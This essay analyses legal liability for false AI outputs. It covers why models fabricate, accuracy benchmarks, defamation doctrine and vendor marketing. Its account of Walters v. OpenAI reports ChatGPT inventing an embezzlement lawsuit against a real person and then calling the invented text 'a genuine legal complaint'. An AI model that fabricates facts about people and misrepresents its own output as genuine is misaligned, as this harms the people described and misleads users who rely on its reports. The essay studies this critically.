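# How Product Framing and Marketing Claims Shape Liability for False AI Outputs

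## Fabricated statements, the people they harm and the claims they can bring

Liability law determines who bears the loss when a generative AI product generates a false statement about a person or business, or gives a user false information. These fabricated outputs, commonly known as hallucinations, are false statements that a system produces without support in its sources. Most of the applicable law developed around newspapers, sellers of goods and professional advisers long before generative AI existed, and courts are still working out how to apply it.

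In a hypothetical case, an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant. The chatbot answers that the applicant was convicted of fraud in 2019, and gives a court and sentence length. No such conviction exists, but the employer hires someone else. The chatbot's vendor advertises it with the words "answers you can trust", and a footer under every answer reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The employer has seen both messages, but the applicant has seen neither and may never learn why the job went to another person.

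### Why language models fabricate

A language model first learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this training pushes a model towards false statements even when the text itself contains none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability above a set threshold, count that as a verdict of "valid"; otherwise count it as "error". A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones in this test will also generate false ones, at roughly twice the rate of its mistakes as a classifier or more. In full:

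err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its misclassification rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. For a birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, the two subtracted terms are small.

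A model learns grammar and spelling well because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the rate of fabrication on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should fabricate at least 20% of birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Much of the information on the web about an ordinary job applicant also appears only once, and hardly any page records that someone has *no* conviction for fraud.

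Later stages of training reduce these errors but do not remove them, partly because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer far more often. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

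They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, which was to produce two answers and decline to respond if they disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. This tradeoff matters legally because whether a vendor took reasonable care depends partly on the alternatives it had and their drawbacks.

Web search helps with one-off facts, since the system no longer depends on what it retained from training, but how much it helps varies with the question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately difficult test built from 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding. For all but the coding questions, models had to cite sources, which an automated judge then fetched and read. Search cut the average fabrication rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. On research questions, it cut the share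 of the model's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but a real, relevant source can still fail to support the claim that cites it. Even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had content that the source did not support, compared with 51.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search switched on.

Those percentages come from hard questions put to models that have since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. It covers 98,020 claims, gathered in March and April 2026, from the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, though an unsupported claim may still be true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search, but adds that a model can decline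 to answer when it is uncertain.

When Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and research papers, models declined to answer more often when the item was invented than when it was real but obscure. They suspect that a few traces in the training data are enough to make a guess worthwhile. They did not test questions about people, but if the pattern carries over, someone with a thin online record is at greater risk of fabricated statements than someone with none.

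### The user, the third party and the person described

In the hypothetical case, the employer is the user. It accepted the vendor's terms, saw the advertising and the footer, and relied on the chatbot's answer. Its loss is that it turned away a good candidate. If the chatbot had instead invented a spotless career for a dishonest applicant, the loss would be whatever harm the employer suffered from hiring that person. An employer that reached the chatbot through a deployer, a business that offers another company's AI system to its own customers, may have seen only the deployer's assurances and warnings.

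Suppose the employer forwards the answer to a recruitment agency, which then drops the applicant. The agency is a third party that acted on the output without using the product. It has no contract with the vendor and may not know that a machine wrote the text, because people who copy an answer into an email usually leave out the footer. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) gives a similar example from journalism. A reporter asks an AI platform about a college football player, and the answer includes an arrest and a cheating accusation that actually involve another player of the same name. The reporter prints both without checking, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the platform. The article's readers see none of the platform's warnings.

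The applicant and the football player are the subjects of the AI's statements. They did not ask the AI anything, agree to any terms or rely on its answers, but they are harmed by what other people come to believe about them. Businesses can be harmed in the same way. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI answer that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to Lambert, the company alleges that customers stopped doing business with it after seeing the statement.

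One person can be both the subject of a false output and a user of the product, and that can change where the case is heard. Lambert also describes a technologist who sued Microsoft because Bing had confused him with a convicted man of almost the same name. Microsoft moved to compel arbitration, which ordinarily rests on an agreement between the parties, and the court granted the motion. Someone described in an output who never signed up for the product has no such agreement.

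### What a defamation plaintiff must prove

Defamation is the natural claim for the person a false output describes, because the plaintiff needs no contract and need not have relied on the statement. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a Bloomberg Government article by two practising lawyers, lists the US elements: a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to a third party, fault, and damage.

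The statement must be about the plaintiff, and readers must be able to take it as fact. A statement that someone was convicted of fraud is clearly a factual claim, though a vendor will argue that its warnings change how a reasonable reader takes the words. Publication means only that the statement reached somebody other than the plaintiff, such as the employer. There would be no publication if the applicant had typed their own name into the chatbot and shown nobody the answer. Damage is easy to show if the employer admits that it rejected the applicant because of the answer, but hard to show if nobody believed it, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where a Georgia court ruled for the vendor in 2025.

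Fault is harder to establish because a model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so attention shifts to the people who built it, tested it, sold it and answered complaints about it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks this requires no new law. Defamation has never required the defendant to write the words, and he cites a 1983 Georgia case over a telephone directory that printed a garage's slogan "Get it in gear" as "Get it in rear". He argues that a vendor is liable if a defective design led to the publication, or if it learned of the falsehood, could have corrected it and kept publishing. His article argues throughout against technology-specific legislation, so he has reason to stress how well the old rules fit. Bloomberg Government, by contrast, points out that the doctrine presumes an identifiable human speaker and that plaintiffs will struggle to show how a model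 produced a given sentence. Both accounts assume that the claim is not blocked by Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's information.

### *Gertz* and the rule against liability without fault

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. The governing decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a police officer. A magazine article falsely described him as an architect of a Communist "frame-up" of the officer and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor checked none of it but added an introduction stating that the author had "conducted extensive research".

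The publisher argued that, since the article dealt with a public issue, Gertz had to prove actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He would probably have lost on that test. A lower court had found no actual malice, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that failing to investigate is not by itself reckless. Recklessness requires the publisher to have been highly aware that the statement was probably false. The editor's unverified assurance about research did not change the finding of no actual malice.

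But the Court refused to apply the test to Gertz. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but private individuals need not. A public figure has general fame or influence or, more commonly, has stepped into a particular controversy to affect its outcome. The Court gave two reasons for treating such people differently. They usually have better access to the media and can answer a falsehood, and most of them have accepted the risk of attention, which a private person has not. The first reason is even stronger for the job applicant, who cannot rebut an answer that appeared on one employer's screen and that the applicant has never seen.

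In *Gertz*, the Court let states set the standard for private plaintiffs "so long as they do not impose liability without fault". In practice, these plaintiffs must prove at least negligence. The older common law held a publisher liable for a defamatory falsehood however careful it had been. Justice White, in dissent, wanted to let states keep that rule, reasoning that a publisher who circulates a falsehood it had no obligation to print is never truly without fault. The majority answered that a publisher forced to guarantee every fact would censor itself. A plaintiff suing an AI vendor must therefore identify something careless in how the vendor designed, tested or corrected the product. Showing that the vendor chose to sell a system it knew would sometimes fabricate is not enough under *Gertz*, although White's argument has obvious appeal against such a vendor.

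*Gertz* also left open a question that matters more for chatbots than for magazines. The Court limited its holding to statements whose content makes the danger to reputation apparent, and reserved the case of a misstatement that would not have warned "a reasonably prudent editor". A chatbot's output generally has no editor, and the user is the first person to read it. A false statement that someone was convicted of fraud would have alarmed anyone who reviewed it, but the Court had no occasion to decide whether the test should assume a human reviewer when there is none.

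The decision also limits damages. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including lost income, lost standing, humiliation and mental anguish, but not presumed damages (awarded without proof of harm) or punitive damages. In 1985 the Court relaxed this limit for statements on matters of purely private concern, in a case where a handful of subscribers received a credit report with a false claim that a business had filed for bankruptcy. A chatbot's answer to a single employer looks much more like that credit report than like a magazine article.

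### Duty, standard of care and the other claims

Outside defamation, claims for carelessness depend on both a duty of care and a standard of care, which are easily confused. The duty is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular class of people, and the standard is how much care that obligation demands. Dickinson illustrates the standard with early elevator law, which required builders to use suitable materials and due diligence. Trade custom was evidence of what diligence required, but it was not conclusive. A builder's failure to meet the standard would not help a plaintiff to whom the builder owed no duty.

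A vendor's accuracy claims, meaning anything it says or shows to tell users they can rely on its outputs, could bear on either question. The employer might cite "Answers you can trust" to argue that the vendor invited it to rely on the outputs and so owed it a duty of care. A court that already recognised a duty to the applicant might treat the slogan as evidence of the performance the vendor thought achievable. A court could accept one argument and reject the other. A Bloomberg Government article states that companies deploying generative models owe a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, "including reputational injury", but it cites no decision in support. The general principle Dickinson states concerns physical harm. Defamation remains the established claim for reputational harm, and it has its own rules on fault.

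Several other bodies of law apply, and most of them favour the user:

- Negligent misrepresentation covers false information, carelessly given, on which someone relies to their loss. The employer could try it, and perhaps the agency; the applicant relied on nothing.
- An express warranty is a seller's specific statement about a product that becomes part of the bargain. A published accuracy rate might qualify, while "answers you can trust" may be puffery, praise too vague to test.
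- Product liability makes manufacturers answer for harm from products that are defective in manufacture, in design, or in their instructions and warnings. It does not depend on a contract with the injured person, which makes it attractive to the person described, but courts developed it mainly for physical injury.
- Consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive marketing and judges an advertisement by its net impression, what the whole of it conveys to a reasonable consumer, fine print included. Regulators can act without waiting for an individual to sue.

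When a vendor tells users to rely on its product in a slogan and to check the answers in a footer, which message counts may depend on who brings the claim. A warning that defeats the employer's reliance may make no difference to an agency that never saw it. The applicant's reputation suffers if the employer believes the answer, even if the footer advised checking it.

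## What vendors say about accuracy, and how their products perform

Many real vendors make more specific accuracy claims than "Answers you can trust", the slogan in the hypothetical case. NexLaw, which sells an AI tool to litigators, claims a "99.9% citation match rate" in *The Honest Guide to Legal AI in 2026* (2026). LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, assured customers in a 2024 post, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, "that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Alexi, another legal AI company, announced "80% accuracy, compared to a lawyer baseline of 71%".

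A product's name can also be a claim, though how much it implies is debatable. Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis's main rival, sells a tool called AI-Assisted Research. A lawyer who opens it expects to find the law, although "Assisted" suggests something more modest. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* describes a 2025 case about a baby monitor marketed as "AI-Powered". The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, accepted the general label because the monitor contained an AI chip, even though internal tests had shown limited accuracy.

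A product's design can suggest reliability without an explicit claim. A link after a sentence implies that the linked page supports it. Google shows AI summaries with its search results, so people who never chose to consult a chatbot will read them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about 60% of Americans say they read AI summaries of search results, while only about 10% say they get news from chatbots. A confident tone also suggests reliability, and whoever sets up the model can influence the tone by instructing it not to hedge. A link or a tone would be hard to prove false on its own, but each contributes to the net impression.

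### Puffery and testable claims

Puffery covers obvious hyperbole and other claims "the truth and accuracy of which cannot be determined", according to past advertising decisions quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Puffery or Not?* (2026). Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) gives the example "the best pizza in the world". If a claim is specific enough to check and is false on its face, the law presumes that it deceived consumers. A literally true advertisement can still mislead through what it implies.

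Context can turn puffery into a testable claim. Loeb & Loeb explain that "world's best" stops being puffery once the advertisement suggests that customer reviews support it, because the advertiser has then given a way to measure "best". Whether a phrase is puffery ultimately depends on how consumers understand it.

Numerical claims are the easiest to identify as testable. SafelyYou, which sells an AI fall-detection system to care homes, advertised that the system detected falls "with over 99% accuracy". Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* lists that phrase with two others from the same campaign, which NAD reviewed in 2026. "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs" is also testable, since "proven" is a claim that proof exists. "Industry-leading capabilities and reliability" would probably be puffery on its own, but a buyer who reads it beside a 99% figure may reasonably think the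 company has measured reliability.

Alexi's advertising is harder to classify. Alexi (2025) called its product "one of the most dependable enterprise-ready AI platforms" and stated in the same sentence that an independent benchmark had confirmed the product's performance. The phrase alone sounds like ordinary boasting, but by Loeb & Loeb's reasoning, the benchmark claim means it is not puffery. The same applies to "best-in-class reasoning", which Alexi attached to a score of 79% on one group of questions.

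NexLaw's 99.9% figure is testable, but it is less clear what it measures. It most naturally means that nearly all the cases the tool cites also appear in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases. A citation could pass that check even if the tool reported the opposite of what the court held. NexLaw admits on the same page, "We're biased", but this refers to its opinion that litigators should buy the product and has no bearing on whether the figure is right.

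Even an honest accuracy figure can mislead readers about how it was measured. CEB's *AI Washing* (2026), a guide from a California legal publisher, warns that an advertised rate may seem to reflect ordinary use when it came from a narrow internal test. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 enforcement actions by the US Federal Trade Commission over deceptive claims about AI.

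### What the warnings cover

Vendors put many of their warnings about accuracy in their terms of service. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern the consumer version of ChatGPT, users agree that "Output may not always be accurate". They must not treat it as "a sole source of truth or factual information" and must check it before using or sharing it. The same clause opens with OpenAI's assurance that it is constantly working to make its services more accurate and reliable.

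OpenAI's terms prohibit users from relying on output about a person to make decisions with legal or other significant consequences for that person, such as employment decisions. If the hypothetical vendor had the same terms, the employer would have broken them by rejecting the applicant because of the chatbot's answer. Business users also agree, as far as the law permits, to cover OpenAI's costs when third parties bring claims arising from the business's use of the service. A vendor with that clause could try to pass the cost of the applicant's lawsuit on to the employer.

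Such terms can have little effect on what the product does. In October 2025 OpenAI changed the wording of its policies on legal and medical advice, and some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked.

Microsoft's terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, had the widest gap between warning and advertising. The October 2025 version stated that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and advised people not to rely on it for important decisions. TechSpot contrasted this with Microsoft's heavy promotion of Copilot, which the company had built into Windows 11 and its productivity software. In April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" that no longer reflected how people used Copilot and promised to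 change it in the next update, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026).

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also disclaim accuracy in their contracts with businesses, according to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*. These contracts typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. The companies' public messages are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes work to "direct people to accurate voting information". TechSpot's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* reported in 2025 that Google was one of four large technology companies that had revised or withdrawn claims about AI products in the previous year.

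Developers and consumers get different products on different terms. OpenAI has separate business terms for its API, which lets other companies connect their software to its models. The API supplies text, and the deployer decides what appears around it, including any warning. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that models accessed through an API may also lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that vendors add to their consumer apps. A deployer could therefore present the same model with more confidence and fewer protections than its vendor does.

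Professional tools tend to come with warnings about how to use them. On the homepage of AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters tells lawyers that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that they should combine it with additional research. This disclaimer is also an accuracy claim, because "occasionally" implies that errors are uncommon.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

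Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that tool in *Hallucination-Free?*, along with Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The researchers set out to check such claims. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without access to any legal database.

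"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested products on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones that the products failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

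An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. This includes some answers that stated the law correctly but cited the wrong case. Refusals to answer, and answers that stated the law correctly but cited no source, counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
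| AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of these products, so the databases helped. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column largely because it rarely gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with roughly 45% for each Thomson Reuters product. AI-Assisted Research also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so it had more opportunities to make errors.

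Many of the errors would be hard to spot. AI-Assisted Research attributed a rule to a U.S. Supreme Court decision that had held the opposite. In another example from Magesh and colleagues, someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense of the term. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

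Thomson Reuters' executives also used "hallucination" inconsistently. One seemed to apply it only to invented cases and statutes, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false response. A court would have to determine what the word meant to buyers before it could decide whether a vendor's claim about hallucinations was false.

Both companies disputed the results. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, showed "approximately 90%" accuracy for the way customers used AI-Assisted Research. It thought the researchers had asked kinds of questions that it rarely or never saw. It had also refused them access to the product three times, and granted it only after they published their first results, which did not cover that product. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Stanford GenAI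 Study Debacle*, 2024).

LexisNexis used the study as an advertisement in a post whose headline said its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. The same post acknowledges that "No Gen AI tool today can deliver 100% accuracy" and explains that the company's promise covers only linked citations. A lawyer who reads the whole post will understand this, but one who has seen only the words "hallucination-free" may think the promise covers more. An implied meaning like this can make a literally true claim misleading.

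Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were deliberately difficult and that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in everyday use. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations, but much weaker evidence against Thomson Reuters' 90% figure, which concerns a different set of questions that outsiders neither chose nor graded.

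### A later test, and who took part

Legal AI has changed a good deal since 2024. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested four products on about 200 research questions from law firms for its benchmark *VLAIR* (2025). Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. Three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. ChatGPT, which can search the web but has no specialist legal database, scored 80%. The specialist tools did score six points higher on average for citing valid and relevant sources.

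These scores cannot show how much the products in the Stanford study have improved, because Vals AI published no results for LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters and used different questions and grading. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores come only from companies willing to release them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

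Alexi's claim to have beaten the lawyers, 80% to 71%, came from this benchmark, in which ChatGPT also scored 80%. The company advertised its 79% on questions about a single jurisdiction too, which tied for the highest score. Every participant except ChatGPT did significantly worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Both of Alexi's figures may be correct, but each leaves out a result that a law firm choosing a product would want to know.

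### Election questions in 2026

In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested six general chatbots with questions about voting in ten US states and compared the answers with official sources. In English, 71% of answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete. A further 16% were right on the main point but had an omission that could mislead a voter, such as a missing deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

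The differences between models were large. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. When the researchers asked in Spanish, the overall rate dropped from 71% to 55%. But the models rarely endorsed the false claims that the researchers built into some of the questions, and none did so more than 4% of the time in English.

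The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, and asked each question only once. They also tested every model except Meta's through a developer interface, so voters using the consumer apps may have received better answers. But users of those apps also ran into serious errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, October 2026) examined more than 3,000 guides that six popular chatbots had written for addresses across the country. The chatbots failed to state the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT invented a US Senate race in Missouri. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information.

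Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, was more positive, finding answers technically accurate but often incomplete.

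### Why one error rate is not enough

These tests all concerned American elections in the same year, but they used different kinds of questions. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* stresses that registration deadlines and polling places vary by state, county and even precinct, and change with every election. A chatbot can much more easily answer whether voting machines were rigged in a past election, because many news articles have covered that question.

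An overall accuracy rate is an average, weighted by how often each kind of question comes up. This is one way that Thomson Reuters' 90% and the Stanford team's 42% could both be right. Suppose that AI-Assisted Research answers 42% of hard questions accurately and 95% of all others, where the 95% is invented for illustration. If h is the share of hard questions, then:

0.42h + 0.95(1 − h) = 0.90

This gives h ≈ 0.09, so the tool would reach 90% overall if about one question in eleven were hard. A lawyer who uses it mainly for hard questions, where lawyers most need research, would see accuracy much closer to 42%.

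Whether a study counts claims or answers matters just as much. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that cited pages did not support 11.0% of individual claims, whereas Forum AI counted answers with at least one error. If an answer makes four claims, and each independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.89⁴, or about 37%. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the two studies did not measure the same thing. But a vendor could describe the same product as 89% or 63% accurate, depending on whether it counted claims or answers.

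Which product looks best can also depend on how a test treats missing answers, as Ask Practical Law AI's results show. A vendor that counts only false statements can improve its figure by making its product decline more questions. That benefits the people whom false answers would have described, but paying customers may find the product useless.

The applicant in the hypothetical case would learn little from any of these figures. The legal and election tests did not cover whether an ordinary person had a criminal conviction. Kalai and colleagues' work suggests that models will often get this kind of one-off fact wrong without search. A vendor could truthfully advertise a low average error rate for a product that fabricates far more often about people who have little written about them online.

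## When a reader may take an AI answer as a statement of fact

In the hypothetical case, the footer under the chatbot's answer may give the vendor a defence against the applicant's defamation claim. If no reasonable reader would take the answer as a statement of fact because of the footer, the claim fails, even though the answer was false and the applicant lost a job because of it. OpenAI made this argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge accepted it, at least for the journalist who had read the output.

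### The reasonable reader test

Courts ask whether a reasonable reader, given the context, would take the words as stating facts about the plaintiff. The test protects parody, insults and obvious exaggeration. The American Enterprise Institute gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine because the jury thought no reasonable reader would believe it described real events.

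The U.S. Supreme Court considered milder qualifications in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A high-school wrestling coach had sued over a newspaper column, saying it falsely accused him of lying under oath. The newspaper argued that the column was opinion. The Court declined to create a separate exemption for opinion, because a statement of opinion can imply a fact that can be proved false. Quoting an earlier decision, the Court wrote that it "would be destructive of the law of libel" if writers could accuse people of crimes and escape liability by adding "I think". Those words show how sure the writer is but do not remove the accusation.

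Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) treat this passage as important in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which a New York University law clinic filed in *Walters* in support of neither side. They also cite a Georgia case in which the defendant had said "I'm not saying" that the plaintiffs were responsible for an "atrocious act". The court held that these words did not overcome the plain meaning of the accusation.

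### The conversation in *Walters*

Frederick Riehl edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Washington state's attorney general, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. He had used ChatGPT since January and had already seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

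Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and entered only the complaint's web address. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021. It first replied, correctly, that it could not retrieve documents and that he should consult a lawyer.

Riehl entered the address again. This time ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When Riehl asked whether it could read the document, it answered yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant. Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. In fact, the lawsuit did not exist, Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the foundation had not accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT later generated the text of the invented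 complaint.

ChatGPT's replies continued to contradict each other. Timestamped extracts in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) show that, about half an hour after the first refusal, ChatGPT gave September 2021 as the limit of its knowledge. Eleven minutes later it denied having access to website directories, but added that it could analyse "files that are publicly accessible on the internet". The real complaint was such a file. In its legal argument, OpenAI quotes the first half of that reply as a warning and omits the second. Near the end of the conversation, ChatGPT described the text it had invented as "a genuine legal complaint".

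OpenAI had also warned Riehl more generally. A notice at login said that the system "may occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information". A line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use said that output might be incorrect "in some situations" and that users should evaluate its accuracy.

Riehl searched for reports of the accusation and found none. The case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated case. He then called the head of the foundation, who said the story was "completely made up". The ABA Journal reports that Riehl learned the accusation was false within about an hour and a half and never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts, and ChatGPT described a different lawsuit with different parties.

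### The ruling on meaning and damages

OpenAI relied on the same warnings when it first tried to end the case in 2023. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) gives no reasons, so it is not a ruling that warnings are insufficient. The order let the lawsuit continue, and both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl had known and thought.

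On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in genuine dispute. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent grounds for the ruling: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters could not show fault, and he could not recover damages.

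To decide what the output meant, the judge asked what "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could have concluded. In the order, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she wrote that such a reader would not have believed that the output stated actual facts "without attempting to verify it". She relied on the disclaimers, Riehl's experience of fictional answers, and the fact that the real lawsuit came after the model's knowledge cutoff. She also held that the output carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl himself did not believe it.

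Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that the claim also failed for lack of publication, because Riehl never circulated the output. Neither Goldman nor Tedone lists this ground, and it would be surprising, since the output did reach Riehl.

The ruling on damages was simpler. At his deposition, Walters agreed with OpenAI's lawyer that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Nobody had suggested to him that they believed the accusation. OpenAI also produced messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" from his lawsuit.

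In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) asked for presumed damages. Georgia law treats a false accusation of crime as harmful without proof of loss, and he pointed out that he could not know whether the accusation had lost him business. He compared his case, in which ChatGPT's statement went to one person, to a 1985 decision about a false credit report sent to five subscribers. But the judge considered the output a matter of public concern, so presumed and punitive damages required actual malice, which she did not find. Georgia law also requires a plaintiff to request a retraction before recovering punitive damages, and Walters had not asked OpenAI for one. He replied that a request would have been futile, because Riehl, who received the statement, already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a past chat.

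The hypothetical applicant, who lost a job, would be in a much better position on damages.

### Testing OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's argument about meaning has a broad version, which can be set out in four steps:

1. OpenAI warns all users that ChatGPT can produce false statements about people.
2. A reasonable user who has received this warning does not take an output as a statement of fact.
3. A statement that no reasonable reader would take as fact is not defamatory.
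4. Therefore, ChatGPT's outputs are not defamatory.

OpenAI asked the court to rule only on the output about Walters, but the first three steps of its argument do not depend on who he is, what Riehl knew or what ChatGPT wrote. Musser and colleagues therefore describe the argument as a request for something close to categorical immunity.

The third step is established law, and Walters did not dispute it. The first step is true of Riehl, although the warnings he saw were too weak to support the argument. Saying that a system "may occasionally" generate incorrect information implies that it usually generates correct information. None of the warnings suggested that ChatGPT's statements about people were not meant as information.

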